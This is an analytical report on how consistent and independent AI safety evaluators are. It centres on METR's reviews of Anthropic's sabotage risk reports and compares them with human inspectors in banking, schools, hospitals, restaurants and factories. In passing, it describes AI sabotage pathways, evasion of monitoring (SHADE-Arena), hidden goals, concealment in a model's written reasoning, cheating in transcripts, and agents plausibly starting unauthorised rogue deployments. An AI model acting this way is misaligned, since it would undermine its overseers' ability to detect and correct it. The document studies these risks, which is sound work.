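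Private correspondence also changed the ratings. When METR reviewed the sabotage report, it originally had a significant issue with Anthropic's evidence on whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan the tasks. METR lowered the issue to minor after Anthropic gave it more details of the scan and of the human checks. METR learned in the same exchange that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but a basic human review of those tasks reduced its concern. It dropped another objection after Anthropic privately explained why Opus 4.6 refused safety-research tasks less often than earlier models, but that explanation isn't public.

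The same private information sometimes lowered one concern and raised another. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Another reviewer could reasonably have given more weight to the possibility of undetected errors and rated other issues as more severe.

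METR also gave weight to public use. People had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks by the time of the review without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its capabilities, and METR says it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion. This is fairly good evidence about capability, since many users would have been trying to get the most out of the model. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle avoid noticeable misbehaviour for months after release, though it considers this very unlikely. Public use also reveals little about sabotage inside Anthropic, and nobody can have this evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

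### How the reviews compare

METR's first review of this kind was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The table shows the number of issues METR listed in an earlier version and the final version of each review.

| Report under review | Significant issues | Minor issues | Verdict on the overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 | Agree that it is very low |
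| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 | Agree that it is very low but not negligible |
| Automated R&D section, May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | Agree that it is very low, but the report's evidence is "inadequate" |

The counts fell mainly because Anthropic improved its reports in response to criticism or, for the R&D section, was expected to. In the February version of the Opus 4.6 review, METR had a significant issue with the claim about training methods. Anthropic's argument concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR pointed out that dangerous goals could also arise in other stages of training. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped the issue and raised its rating of the claim from "Mostly agree" to "Agree", but its overall verdict did not change.

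METR (2026) recommends that readers use the February version because it covers the report as METR originally received it. Publishing that version is useful because readers could not have seen from the final version alone how well Anthropic argued before it had outside help.

In the pilot review, METR did more fact-checking than it describes for the Opus 4.6 report. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to interview only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also asked for more detail on five subjects, including whether training had pushed the models to hide things in their written reasoning. Anthropic had first described that pressure as negligible. METR could easily have accepted this, but it asked Anthropic to look again, and Anthropic found that the description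 might be wrong and revised parts of the report.

The R&D review shows most clearly that METR judges a developer's argument separately from the risk itself. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish employees who put the chance at 40% from those who put it at 1%.

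Five employees first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them individually, and four then chose the lowest option, while the fifth never directly answered the question. METR doubted that such surveys produce accurate estimates, given its own research on how developers judge AI's effect on their work. It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. METR concluded that the report's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own test results and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

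METR had already discussed this survey in March, when it believed that all five employees had changed their answers, and had rated its objection as minor. In the final R&D review, two of its four significant issues concern the survey. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the argument about R&D relies on the survey much more than the argument about sabotage does. But in March METR also named the survey as the main evidence for one of the two weakest parts of Anthropic's case, so another reviewer could have rated the objection as significant then.

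The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report differ greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic gave METR extensive other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risks had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

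### The case for and against an overall judgment

Nobody can write a complete checklist for a new argument. Bowman says that Anthropic had expected to defend three largely independent points: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend it, and that safeguards would stop it. None was strong enough alone, so Anthropic made a few dozen smaller claims and combined them separately for each pathway. A form designed for the expected argument would have fit the actual one poorly. The structure has kept changing, from three general claims in the pilot to four for Opus 4.6 and eight in the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026).

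Even so, a checklist helped produce the most concrete correction in the pilot review. The error about training pressure came to light because METR asked Anthropic a fixed question and then followed up on the answer. Fixed questions work well for gathering facts that matter to almost any safety argument, such as how the developer trained the model, but they help less with deciding whether those facts show that the risk is low.

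The main weakness of an overall judgment is that it has no fixed bar for failure. METR found no critical issues in the pilot, Opus 4.6 or May reviews, but it did not say in advance what would count as one. The models may have posed little risk, in which case strict and lenient reviewers would both have given three favourable verdicts. Readers cannot tell from the published ratings which kind of reviewer METR was.

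METR similarly criticises Anthropic for making few falsifiable predictions about what Opus 4.6 could do, and for never specifying how much misaligned behaviour would count against the company's claims. METR could apply the same standard to its own reviews by stating beforehand which findings would lead it to reject a report. Such a list would be incomplete, but readers could hold METR to it when a difficult case arises.

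### Could a second reviewer reach the same verdict?

A second reviewer could reproduce some of METR's objections from published documents. For example, METR pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion would apply less well to future models if another major AI developer began using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic listed this assumption in its pilot report but not in the later one.

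The second reviewer could not reproduce the ratings that depended on private answers, or check METR's view that training had changed substantially between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR says the redacted passages did not have a large influence on its conclusions, so this reviewer might well reach the same overall verdict. But the reviewer would also have to decide how much weight to give public use and METR's own tests, and the rating scheme includes no guidance on that.

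*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a forum post by an outside reader, calls the pilot report's low-risk conclusion unsurprising but says such fuzzy evidence leaves "a lot of wiggle room to disagree". The post finds relatively weak evidence against three pathways: leaks that harm the developer, a model running unauthorised copies inside the company, and the poisoning of training data. METR lowered its ratings for only two pathways, the poisoning of training data and the targeted sabotage of safety research. Both readers accepted the low-risk conclusion, but the poisoning of training data was the only pathway they both singled out. They were asking slightly different questions, since METR's lower ratings concerned missing information about how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of each pathway.

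Anthropic's internal team also reviewed the pilot report. Bowman and colleagues record that both the internal team and METR endorsed the stated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments. This is only weak evidence that reviewers working separately would agree, because METR had a draft of the internal review while working on its own review.

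## How much do verdicts differ when inspectors apply the same criteria?

Researchers measure how often reviewers agree by having them judge the same cases separately and comparing their verdicts. They have done this with school inspectors, hospital inspectors and people who grade AI models' answers. Agreement ranges from nearly complete to worse than chance. Nobody has published such a comparison for the most important verdicts in AI safety, such as whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

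### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two inspectors reach the same verdict. This can be misleading, because two inspectors who pass almost everything will usually agree even if they pick their few failures at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the inspectors' actual agreement with the agreement expected if each had assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own pass rate.

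Suppose two inspectors judge the same 100 restaurants, with these results:

| | Second inspector fails | Second inspector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| First inspector passes | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 90%. Each inspector fails 15% of the restaurants and passes 85%, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.0225 + 0.7225 = 0.745, or 74.5%.

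Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 ≈ 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The disagreement is more serious for restaurant owners than it looks from the 90% figure, because the second inspector would have passed five of the 15 restaurants that the first inspector failed.

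Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If the inspectors had both failed 45 restaurants, both passed 45 and again disagreed on ten, each failing five that the other passed, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. If they had both failed only two and both passed 88, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.23. A low kappa can therefore mean that the inspectors judge differently or that nearly all the cases pass or nearly all fail.

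Researchers also use Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two raters and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For numerical scores, they can use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Perfect agreement gives a value of 1 on both. None of these statistics measures whether the inspectors are right, because two inspectors can agree perfectly when both are wrong, for example if they overlook the same rats in a kitchen.

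### Bias and noise

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes bias, which is error that people share, from noise, which is scatter in their judgments. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. If inspectors underrate a hazard by 3 points on average, and their ratings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4, the average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Correcting the shared error would remove only 9 of the 25. An agreement study can detect only the noise, because it compares inspectors with one another and not with the truth.

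The amount of noise often surprises an organisation's leaders. Sibony and Sunstein describe a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. At an insurance company, noise in premiums was five times what executives had expected.

Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three parts. Level noise is a difference in general severity, pattern noise is a difference in how people judge particular cases, and occasion noise is a difference between one person's judgments of the same case at different times. Suppose an inspector rates three kitchens 2, 3 and 4 out of five. A stricter colleague rates them 1, 2 and 3. This is level noise, and anyone who knows about it can correct it by adding a point to each rating. Another colleague rates them 4, 3 and 2, which is pattern noise. The average is the same but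 the order is reversed, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct it. If the first inspector later returns to the unchanged kitchens and rates them 3, 3 and 4, that is occasion noise. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is often the largest of the three, although people notice it least.

### Bank supervisors

The best evidence that some inspectors are generally more severe than others comes from American banking. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Each examination ends in a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on six components such as capital, earnings and management. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Banks can change supervisors by changing their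 charter, and a weak bank might look for a lenient one. But because the rotation is fixed, neither kind of supervisor should regularly examine banks in worse condition.

Federal supervisors were stricter than state supervisors, making 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. The gap was about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's rating over time, and it was widest for management, where supervisors probably have the most discretion. But ratings seldom changed, so the average effect was small in absolute terms. A bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points at the first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 at the next state one.

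These figures do not show how often two supervisors would disagree about the same bank on the same day, because the examinations were usually a year or more apart. They may also understate the difference in severity, since there is some evidence that banks improved their accounts before a federal visit. States with more lenient supervisors had higher bank failure rates, which suggests that some of the leniency was a mistake rather than an equally good reading of the criteria.

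### School inspectors

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, compared inspectors' decisions more directly by sending two inspectors to each primary school in the study on the same day to work separately (*Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?*, 2017). Every school had been rated "good" at its last inspection. Each inspector could confirm that rating or request a full inspection, either because the school might be outstanding or because there was too little evidence that it was still good. The inspectors submitted their decisions before they were allowed to confer.

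The two inspectors agreed in 22 of 24 schools, or 92%. Ofsted calculated a weighted kappa of 0.795, which counts a disagreement between the two extreme options as more serious than one between neighbouring options. The unweighted kappa is about 0.85. The weighted figure is lower because one of the two disagreements was as large as the scale allowed. In that case, both inspectors had heard the same opening presentation from the school's leaders, but one thought the school might be outstanding and the other was not convinced that it was still good. Both therefore requested a full inspection, which found the school to be good.

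The result is encouraging but imprecise. With 24 schools, the 95% confidence interval for raw agreement runs from about 74% to 98%. Ofsted had wanted about 80 schools, but regional offices cancelled many of the double visits and some headteachers opted out. The inspectors also attended the opening meeting together, and some spoke to each other later in the day, which may have raised agreement. But they often reached the same decision in different ways. In one school, an inspector became worried about child safety by 10:15 after interviewing the chair of governors. The other was touring the school at the time and reached the same conclusion hours later from what pupils said about bullying.

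### Hospital inspectors

Ofsted's inspectors had to find their own evidence, so they could disagree because they had seen different things. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) removed that source of disagreement in *Are inspectors’ assessments reliable?* by giving everyone the same text. They surveyed people who had recently inspected English hospitals for the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health regulator. The 286 inspectors read ten short extracts from past reports, rated each one on a four-point scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding", and assigned it to one of five domains, such as safety or leadership.

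For individual inspectors, alpha was about 0.79 on the ratings but only 0.34 on the domains. When Boyd and colleagues simulated groups of five inspectors deciding by majority vote, alpha rose to 0.85 on the ratings and 0.55 on the domains.

Agreement on individual extracts varied widely around the averages. On one extract, 93% of inspectors chose "good". On another, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good", so two inspectors picked at random would have agreed only about half the time. The alpha for domains ranged from 0.07 to 0.94 across extracts.

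Interviews and observations of real inspections helped explain the disagreements. The CQC's policy was to rate the current quality of a service, but some inspectors gave credit for improvements that new managers had begun. One team argued about a department with three "never events" (serious errors that should never happen) in six months. One member asked how anyone could call it good, while another said its measures to prevent a recurrence were the best they had ever seen. Both points were reasonable, and the written categories did not settle how much the response should count. Inspectors' professions explained little of the variation.

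### Why some inspectors agree more than others

How often inspectors agree in a study depends in large part on how many borderline cases the researchers included. At one school that Ofsted inspected, the headteacher had already concluded that the school required improvement, and neither inspector found an immediate reason to doubt it. Inspectors will agree on cases like this under almost any criteria, but they split evenly on a hospital service on the border between two ratings.

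Broad categories should also help, because inspectors have fewer boundaries to disagree about. Ofsted's inspectors had only three options, and two of them allowed an undecided inspector to ask for more evidence. But when Boyd and colleagues merged "good" and "outstanding" in their data, alpha rose by only 0.05, which could be due to chance. Overlap between categories may matter more than their number. For example, poor translation services make a hospital less safe, less responsive and less effective, so an inspector could reasonably choose any of those domains.

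Simplifying criteria can also make them worse. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) acknowledges that a standard list of yes-or-no questions might make two teams more likely to agree, but says most people would not think it the best way to judge the quality of education.

Shared training is a plausible cause of agreement, but neither study tested it, and Ofsted presents it only as a hypothesis. All the Ofsted inspectors in the experiment were the same grade, while the CQC's teams combined its own staff with doctors, nurses, managers and patient representatives. Experience alone may not increase agreement, since more experienced hospital inspectors disagreed more in some cases. Working for the same inspectorate does not ensure agreement either. Boyd and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which nursing-home inspectors differed significantly on 14 of 25 criteria.

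### People who grade AI models

Most of the direct evidence on AI evaluators concerns people who judge whether a model's answers are harmful. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) covers replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful output, and *DisaBench* (2026) covers harms to disabled people. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were suicidal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists rated single replies to people describing psychiatric symptoms.

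| Study | Graders | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | 17 people | Replies from four models, five-point harm scale | Alpha 0.80 overall, 0.53 to 0.82 by model |
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians, three per conversation | 90 conversations, four categories on each of five dimensions | Alpha 0.77 |
| *DisaBench* | Four raters, with a fifth for disputes | 525 pairs of prompt and response, harmful or safe | Average kappa 0.31, range 0.10 to 0.72 |
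| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 replies, five-point scales on eight factors | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |

Both mental-health studies used qualified professionals, a written rubric and some calibration beforehand, yet one found good agreement and the other found very little. Jafari and colleagues found the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, where safety matters most. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different views of good care. One prioritized safety, one prioritized keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not remove such disagreement, and that averaging the three ratings would produce a compromise among incompatible clinical approaches.

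The other study suggests that the form of the rubric also matters. Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians 30 specific items to check, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. The most serious failing on a dimension determined the rating for that dimension, so a clinician had little room to excuse the failing because the reply was warm. The clinicians also saw a whole conversation, worked for the same company and received feedback after each batch of 30. They were unanimous on 75% of the ratings. Either study's result could change with different material, and an ICC is not directly comparable with an alpha, so comparing the two studies cannot show which of these differences mattered.

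The higher agreement also does not prove that the 30 items are the right ones. Graders using a detailed form can agree because its writers settled a professional dispute before the grading began. The clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and a psychiatrist who puts engagement first might reject some of the items.

Some of the disagreement among graders arises because some are stricter overall. In *DisaBench*, the raters' median scores for how harmful the prompts were ranged from 2 to 4, but the raters ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among four models used as graders, which ranked chatbots consistently on what it calls cognitive attributes but gave them substantially different scores. The models' reliability on safety was poor. A difference in strictness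 alone has little effect on rankings, but it matters a great deal when a policy sets an absolute threshold, because a stricter grader will find more models unsafe.

Graders seldom confuse harmless answers with extremely harmful ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested eight model releases, found that most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". In the earlier red-teaming study, the most common disagreement was over whether a model had refused completely or had given a harmless reply. These differences can still change a verdict if the evaluator reduces the scale to safe or unsafe and the cut-off falls between the ratings the graders gave.

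The way an evaluator resolves disagreements between graders can affect the result more than any single grader does. The *DisaBench* raters disagreed on 143 of the 525 pairs. A fifth rater called 57 of these harmful and 86 safe, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%. Counting every disputed pair as safe would have given a rate of about 13%, counting every one as harmful would have given 40%, and leaving them all out would have given 17.5%.

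Occasion noise has received less attention. Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as noise-free because the same input should produce the same output, but this is not always true of language models. Still, Bentley and colleagues found stable ratings across different grading models and repeated evaluations of the same conversations. Their grading model also agreed well with the clinicians' majority verdict (alpha = 0.81). None of these studies appears to have asked its human graders to judge the same answers again weeks later.

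### Organisations that test the same model

Two organisations can get different scores for the same model even on tests with a fixed answer key. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, from eight reporting organisations. For six models, scores from different organisations differed by more than the project's threshold for treating results as comparable. Readers would struggle to find out why, because 98% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

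*Every Eval Ever* (2026) suggests some reasons results can differ even when nobody disagrees about what counts as dangerous. It reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of tests, and compared the scores with the official ones question by question. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and the paper attributes the rest to randomness in the models' answers. On another benchmark, no comparison was possible because the official run and the rerun had drawn different questions using the same procedure. Elsewhere, some answers were empty or cut off.

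Judgments of danger leave more room for disagreement. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), organisations differ substantially in what they count as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and often do not state their criteria for passing or failing a model. But the paper does not measure how often these differences lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

No published study shows whether any two government institutes, working separately, would reach the same verdict. The institutes have had some opportunity to find out, because their international network has published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines all three and finds no later one. It records details such as who designed the tests and whether each institute ran models itself, but not whether the institutes would have agreed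 if they had worked separately.

### Audits without common criteria

Researchers can measure agreement only if evaluators apply the same criteria, and AI auditors often do not. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They identified 33 qualities that the audits aimed to assess, from robustness to fairness, and concluded that evaluation criteria "vary significantly". Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Over half did not specify an auditor role, so it is often unclear whose judgment a second auditor would be checking.

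The review covers only one kind of audit and misses the two years of work since Davis and colleagues searched for documents in November 2024. About two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method without applying an existing one, so the review may exaggerate how much audits vary in practice. Auditors who use different criteria might still agree if they used the same ones. The reviewers also had to use their own judgment, and they agreed 82% of the time when screening the first 50 documents for inclusion.

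No one has measured how closely reviewers of the same risk report agree, how far two skilled teams differ in what they can get the same model to do, or whether one evaluator would repeat a verdict after a few months (occasion noise). METR changed its mind about Anthropic's employee survey, but the argument under review had also changed, so this is not a clean example of occasion noise.

Such measurements would be difficult with so few cases. METR accepted the developer's overall conclusion in its pilot, Opus 4.6 and May reviews. If a second reviewer had separately approved all three, raw agreement would be 100%, but so would chance agreement, and the formula for kappa would divide zero by zero. Until at least one reviewer rejects a report, kappa cannot distinguish two careful reviewers from two who approve everything.

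## What pressures shape an evaluator's choices?

Evaluators who interpret the criteria the same way may still reach different verdicts because they work under different conditions. One may be short of time, another may be paid by the company under test, and another may need that company's permission to test its next model. Researchers have measured how workload and payment affect restaurant and factory inspectors, but the evidence on AI evaluators comes mainly from their own disclosures and news reports.

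### How overworked officials cope

Lipsky's account of street-level bureaucrats starts from a shortage of time. Suppose a benefits officer works 40 hours a week and receives 80 claims that each need two hours, for a total of 160 hours of work. Lipsky argued that demand for a public service tends to grow as the service improves, so hiring more staff may bring only brief relief.

The officer's goals also conflict. She is supposed to respond to each claimant's circumstances but treat everyone alike, and to help people in need but protect public money. Her instructions do not specify how much of one goal to give up for another. Her managers cannot easily tell whether she decided a claim well, so they may count how many she closes, which gives her a reason to prefer the quick ones.

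She also depends somewhat on the claimants, since she cannot finish a claim if the claimant withholds documents or disputes every question. But the claimants depend on her far more. Most are poor and cannot take their claims to a competing office, so she loses little by displeasing them.

Lipsky described several ways officials respond to these pressures. They ration their effort, for example by making people wait or telling them little about what they could claim. They simplify cases by sorting them by a sign they can read quickly. The officer might spend a quarter of an hour on each claim, 20 hours in all, and use the other 20 to examine ten suspicious-looking claims properly. Officials may also favour cases likely to count as successes, which Lipsky called "creaming", and lower their own expectations of what the job can achieve.

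These responses become routines. An officer who began treating a missing payslip as a warning sign during one busy month may still do so years later, which makes the process harder for an honest claimant who has lost one. Lipsky's explanation does not require officials to be lazy or corrupt. Many take the job because they want to help people, and the routines let them cope with the work.

### How far this applies to AI evaluators

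AI evaluators also run short of time, usually because of a release date rather than a queue of cases, and some of their responses resemble those of caseworkers. METR, for example, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in much less depth than another. Rationing effort this way is sensible, but it also determines where a reviewer is likely to find problems. Evaluators who choose tasks because software can grade them are doing something close to creaming, the practice of selecting the cases most likely to succeed.

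AISI's default use of live internet access in its hacking tests is the closest match to one of Lipsky's routines. The default stayed in place after the judgment behind it no longer applied, although this does not prove that overwork was the cause.

Evaluators' goals conflict too. CAISI is responsible for both assessing national security risks and defending American companies against foreign regulation. A finding that an American model is dangerous would help with security but could give foreign regulators an argument for stricter rules.

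The comparison is weaker in other respects. Lipsky's officials simplify because they process large numbers of people, whereas an AI evaluator may spend weeks examining one model in detail. But having few cases creates a different pressure, because each one matters more. A benefits officer hardly notices if one claimant stops cooperating, but an evaluator that works with four companies loses a quarter of its subjects if one leaves.

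Expertise probably protects evaluators from pressure less than it seems to. The officials Lipsky studied included teachers and lawyers, who were highly trained and still had too much to do. Expert evaluators may notice more, but outsiders also find their choices harder to question. Skilled staff could also work elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent even though it pays less than the private sector. Some of the better-paid jobs are presumably at the companies AISI tests, which could make an evaluator reluctant to offend a future employer, but there is no direct evidence that this has affected a verdict.

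The largest difference between evaluators and the officials Lipsky studied is in how much power they hold. A claimant needs the officer's approval and has nowhere else to go. An AI developer can usually release its model without an outside evaluator's approval, while the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to do its most useful work. The EU AI Office is an exception because the law allows the European Commission to demand access. Lipsky's officials could be careless or harsh with the people they dealt with at little risk to themselves. Most other evaluators are more likely to err by being too lenient, because they depend on the companies they evaluate.

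Lipsky's theory therefore explains how AI evaluators save effort better than it explains why they might favour a developer. Auditors who depend on the businesses they examine are a better comparison for favouritism.

### Workload in restaurant inspections

Maria Ibáñez and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School studied how an inspector's daily schedule affects the number of violations the inspector records. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations*, their data covered 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors over several years, at 3,399 restaurants, grocers and schools in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors visited each establishment between three and four times on average, so the data contain many visits to the same place at different points in an inspector's day. Ibáñez also spent several weeks accompanying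 inspectors on their rounds.

On average, inspectors cited fewer violations at each successive establishment they visited in a day. They also worked faster and cited fewer violations when an inspection might keep them at work later than usual. Ibáñez and Toffel attribute the first pattern to fatigue, since an inspector has to notice a violation, document it and sometimes defend it to the staff. They attribute the second to rushing.

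Inspectors also tended to find more violations at an establishment if they had just found more than usual at the previous one. For example, if a restaurant had two violations at its last inspection and now has five or six, the grocer inspected next may receive a stricter inspection, although nothing about the grocer has changed. An unusually clean establishment had no apparent effect on the next inspection.

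These differences can matter to a business because inspectors found an average of only 2.4 violations per visit. One violation more or fewer puts an establishment 42% away from that average.

The study was observational, and inspectors do not choose their routes at random. An inspector who visits the dirtiest kitchens first would record fewer violations later in the day even without getting tired. Repeated visits to the same establishments help separate the effect of fatigue from that of route choice, but a true experiment would randomize the order of visits.

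The national estimates of the benefits are much less secure than the finding that scrutiny falls during the day. Ibáñez and Toffel calculated that inspectors could cite 240,999 more violations a year across the United States, and that this would prevent 19.01 million cases of foodborne illness. That is about 40% of the country's estimated 48 million annual cases, and it implies that each additional citation would prevent about 79 illnesses. The calculation also assumes both that managers would remove the effects of fatigue and late working and that inspectors would become twice as responsive to a bad previous visit. A new timetable could achieve only the first of these changes.

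Some AI evaluators read or grade hundreds of transcripts, and they may miss more as they tire. Suppose two models each cheat in 20 runs, and a reviewer reads the first model's transcripts in the morning and the second's in the afternoon. If the reviewer catches 90% of the cheating in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, the first model will have 18 recorded cases and the second 16. The second will look more honest only because the reviewer was tired. Reading the transcripts in random order would remove the bias between the models, although the reviewer would still miss some cases. Nobody appears to have measured whether this kind of fatigue affects evaluators' verdicts on AI models.

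### Payment and familiarity in factory audits

Restaurant inspectors work for local government, so they avoid the pressure of being paid by the business they inspect. Private auditors who check factories for multinational companies face that pressure directly, because the factory sometimes pays for the audit. These auditors compare working conditions with the buyer's code of conduct, which typically covers matters such as child labour, pay and safety. The buyer, often on another continent, relies on their report.

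*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when every member was a man.

The finding about payment fits the theory that auditors avoid displeasing a customer who could hire someone else next time. But suppliers who pay for their own audits may differ from those who don't; for example, they might run better factories and want a report that proves it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers ran an experiment that changed how environmental auditors were assigned and paid. It gives stronger evidence that such arrangements affect what auditors report.

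An auditor may find fewer violations on a repeat visit because the factory corrected those found the first time. But if returning auditors report fewer violations than newcomers do at factories with similar audit histories, familiarity is a plausible cause. A returning auditor may have come to trust the managers, may look only where problems appeared last time, or may not want to report something that was already there on the first visit.

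Readers cannot tell from the number of reported violations how many the factory had. A team that reports more may be more thorough, or may record trivial faults that another team would ignore. This matters most for the finding that all-male teams reported fewer violations, since the finding does not explain why. The effects of experience and training are easier to interpret, because people who know what to look for should find more violations.

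The factory study suggests using experienced people who have not examined the same company before. This is hard to do in AI evaluation because few people can review a frontier developer's safety argument, and many of them have already worked with the main companies. METR, for example, has reviewed several Anthropic reports in succession. Its familiarity with them helped it notice that the Opus 4.6 report no longer listed an assumption from the pilot report, which a newcomer could have missed. That familiarity may also have made METR more willing to accept explanations from people it had found reliable before. The factory study cannot show which effect is larger in METR's case.

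Payment is a more direct concern for commercial firms that test models under contract. A firm that a developer pays to test its models is in much the same position as an auditor paid by the factory it inspects. A non-profit or government institute may avoid that pressure but still depend on the developer for access.

### Dependence on a company's cooperation

METR, an evaluator, gives the most detailed account of this dependence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether AI agents that developers use internally could begin a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored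 AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report on all four.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against the companies' attempts to stop them. It expected their robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But the companies kept other forms of control.

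Any participating company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore have withdrawn, and the report would have covered only the companies that remained. If every company with a serious problem had left, the report would have described no serious problems, however common they were. There is no sign that this happened, but there would be no sign if a company had left without public notice.

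The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a "subjective judgment call". The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark the omissions, so readers saw less support for those claims than METR had. Readers also had to trust METR's view of what mattered, as they did when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions, but here they knew less about what was missing.

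METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise, such as the silent exit, and smaller decisions along the way. For example, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so readers would get little help in working out which of the four had the weakest safeguards.

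METR left out some unflattering claims. A reader commenting below the report's summary described this as a way to preserve relationships, but METR says it omitted the claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That is good editorial practice if METR applied the same test to flattering claims, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. Requiring slightly stronger proof for criticism than for praise would bias a report even if every sentence in it were true.

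METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these considerations, and calls the exercise an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat. The report's content gives this defence some support, because an evaluator mainly interested in pleasing four developers would be unlikely to have concluded that the developers' own agents could plausibly start operating without permission. The reassuring half of the conclusion is harder to assess, since it depends more on confidential information about the companies' security and monitoring.

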